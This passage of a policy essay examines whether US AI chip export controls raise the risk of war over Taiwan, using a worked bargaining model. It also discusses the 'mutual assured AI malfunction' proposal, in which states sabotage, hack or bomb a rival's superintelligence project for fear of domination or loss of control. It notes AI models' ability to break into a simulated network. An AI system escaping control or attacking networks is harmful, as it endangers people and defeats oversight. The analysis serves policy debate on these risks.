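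Chip controls give China much less reason to risk war than the American oil embargo gave Japan in 1941, though people who fear war sometimes compare the two. The embargo would have left Japan's navy without fuel, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within months. A shortage of AI chips doesn't threaten to immobilise China's armed forces, and China's own chip supply is growing.

Supporters of the controls also argue that they lower the risk of war. If advanced AI would make China's forces much stronger, delaying it would leave Beijing less confident of taking Taiwan and give Taiwan and its partners more time to prepare. Shifts in power are dangerous because a country that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995.

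In a simplified version of his reasoning, China has a chance p of winning a war over Taiwan today and a chance q later. The war would inflict losses of c on China and d on its opponents, as fractions of the prize's value. Fighting now is worth p − c to China. If it waits, the best settlement it can get is worth q + d, because its opponents would concede up to d more than q to avoid fighting. China therefore attacks if p − q is greater than c + d.

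Suppose p is 0.6, q is 0.2, c is 0.3 and d is 0.2. The loss from waiting is 0.4, which is less than the total cost of war, 0.5, so China waits. If lower dependence on TSMC reduced c to 0.15, the total cost would fall to 0.35 and China would attack. If power also shifted more slowly, so that q were 0.4, the loss from waiting would be only 0.2 and China would wait even with the lower cost.

The controls could affect that shift in either direction. They delay the growth of Chinese power, which should make American leaders less afraid of being overtaken. But if AI is about to give the United States a decisive military advantage, the controls also increase what China expects to lose by waiting. Anyone who wanted a large American lead would have to persuade Beijing that Washington would not use it to settle Taiwan's status.

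The evidence for all of this is very weak. The International Center for Law & Economics presents the weaker restraint only as a possibility, and no public document shows Chinese leaders weighing an invasion against their supply of chips. Military contacts between the two countries have followed tensions over Taiwan more closely than chip policy. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, because the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the controls. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026, though the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

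### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested another way to prevent a dangerous race. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta. They think great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it, and either would harm them.

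The three call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country could begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the rival's data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects such attacks, that should deter each from trying to build superintelligence alone. To make the threats less dangerous, the three recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond and build large data centres away from cities.

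Chip controls are a secondary part of this strategy. The three want governments to track AI chips as they track materials for nuclear weapons, chiefly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. They also want the United States to make more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan. Holding China back is less important, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to stop either great power from trying to dominate.

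The controls could make this deterrence less stable. The United States can stop a Chinese company's project in a Malaysian data centre by pressuring the owner or denying it more chips. If the company moves the project to a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips, the United States has to hack or bomb a site on Chinese territory to stop it. Deterrence also requires each country to be able to threaten the other's projects. American models were much better than the best open-weight Chinese model at breaking into the simulated company network described earlier. If that gap grows, bombing could become China's only reliable response, although China also has many skilled human hackers.

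The main objection is that nobody knows when to attack. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a project to build superintelligence looks much like any other large training run. Suppose one in 100 large projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies identify 90% of the real bids but also raise false alarms about 5% of the other projects. Only about 15% of their alarms would be genuine (0.009 ÷ 0.0585), so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack an ordinary project. If it waited to be sure, it might act too late, because the rival could already have copied the finished model to other sites.

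Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that a country could start with secret sabotage instead of bombs. Spoiling a training run wastes the victim's time and money but kills nobody, so a false alarm need not start a war. That is reasonable for milder sabotage, but a government that discovers foreign hackers in its most important data centre can't easily tell whether they have come to spoil one training run or to prepare for a larger attack. The incident channel announced in September could help with an accident, but a country that had secretly attacked its rival's data centre would be unlikely to use it to admit the attack.
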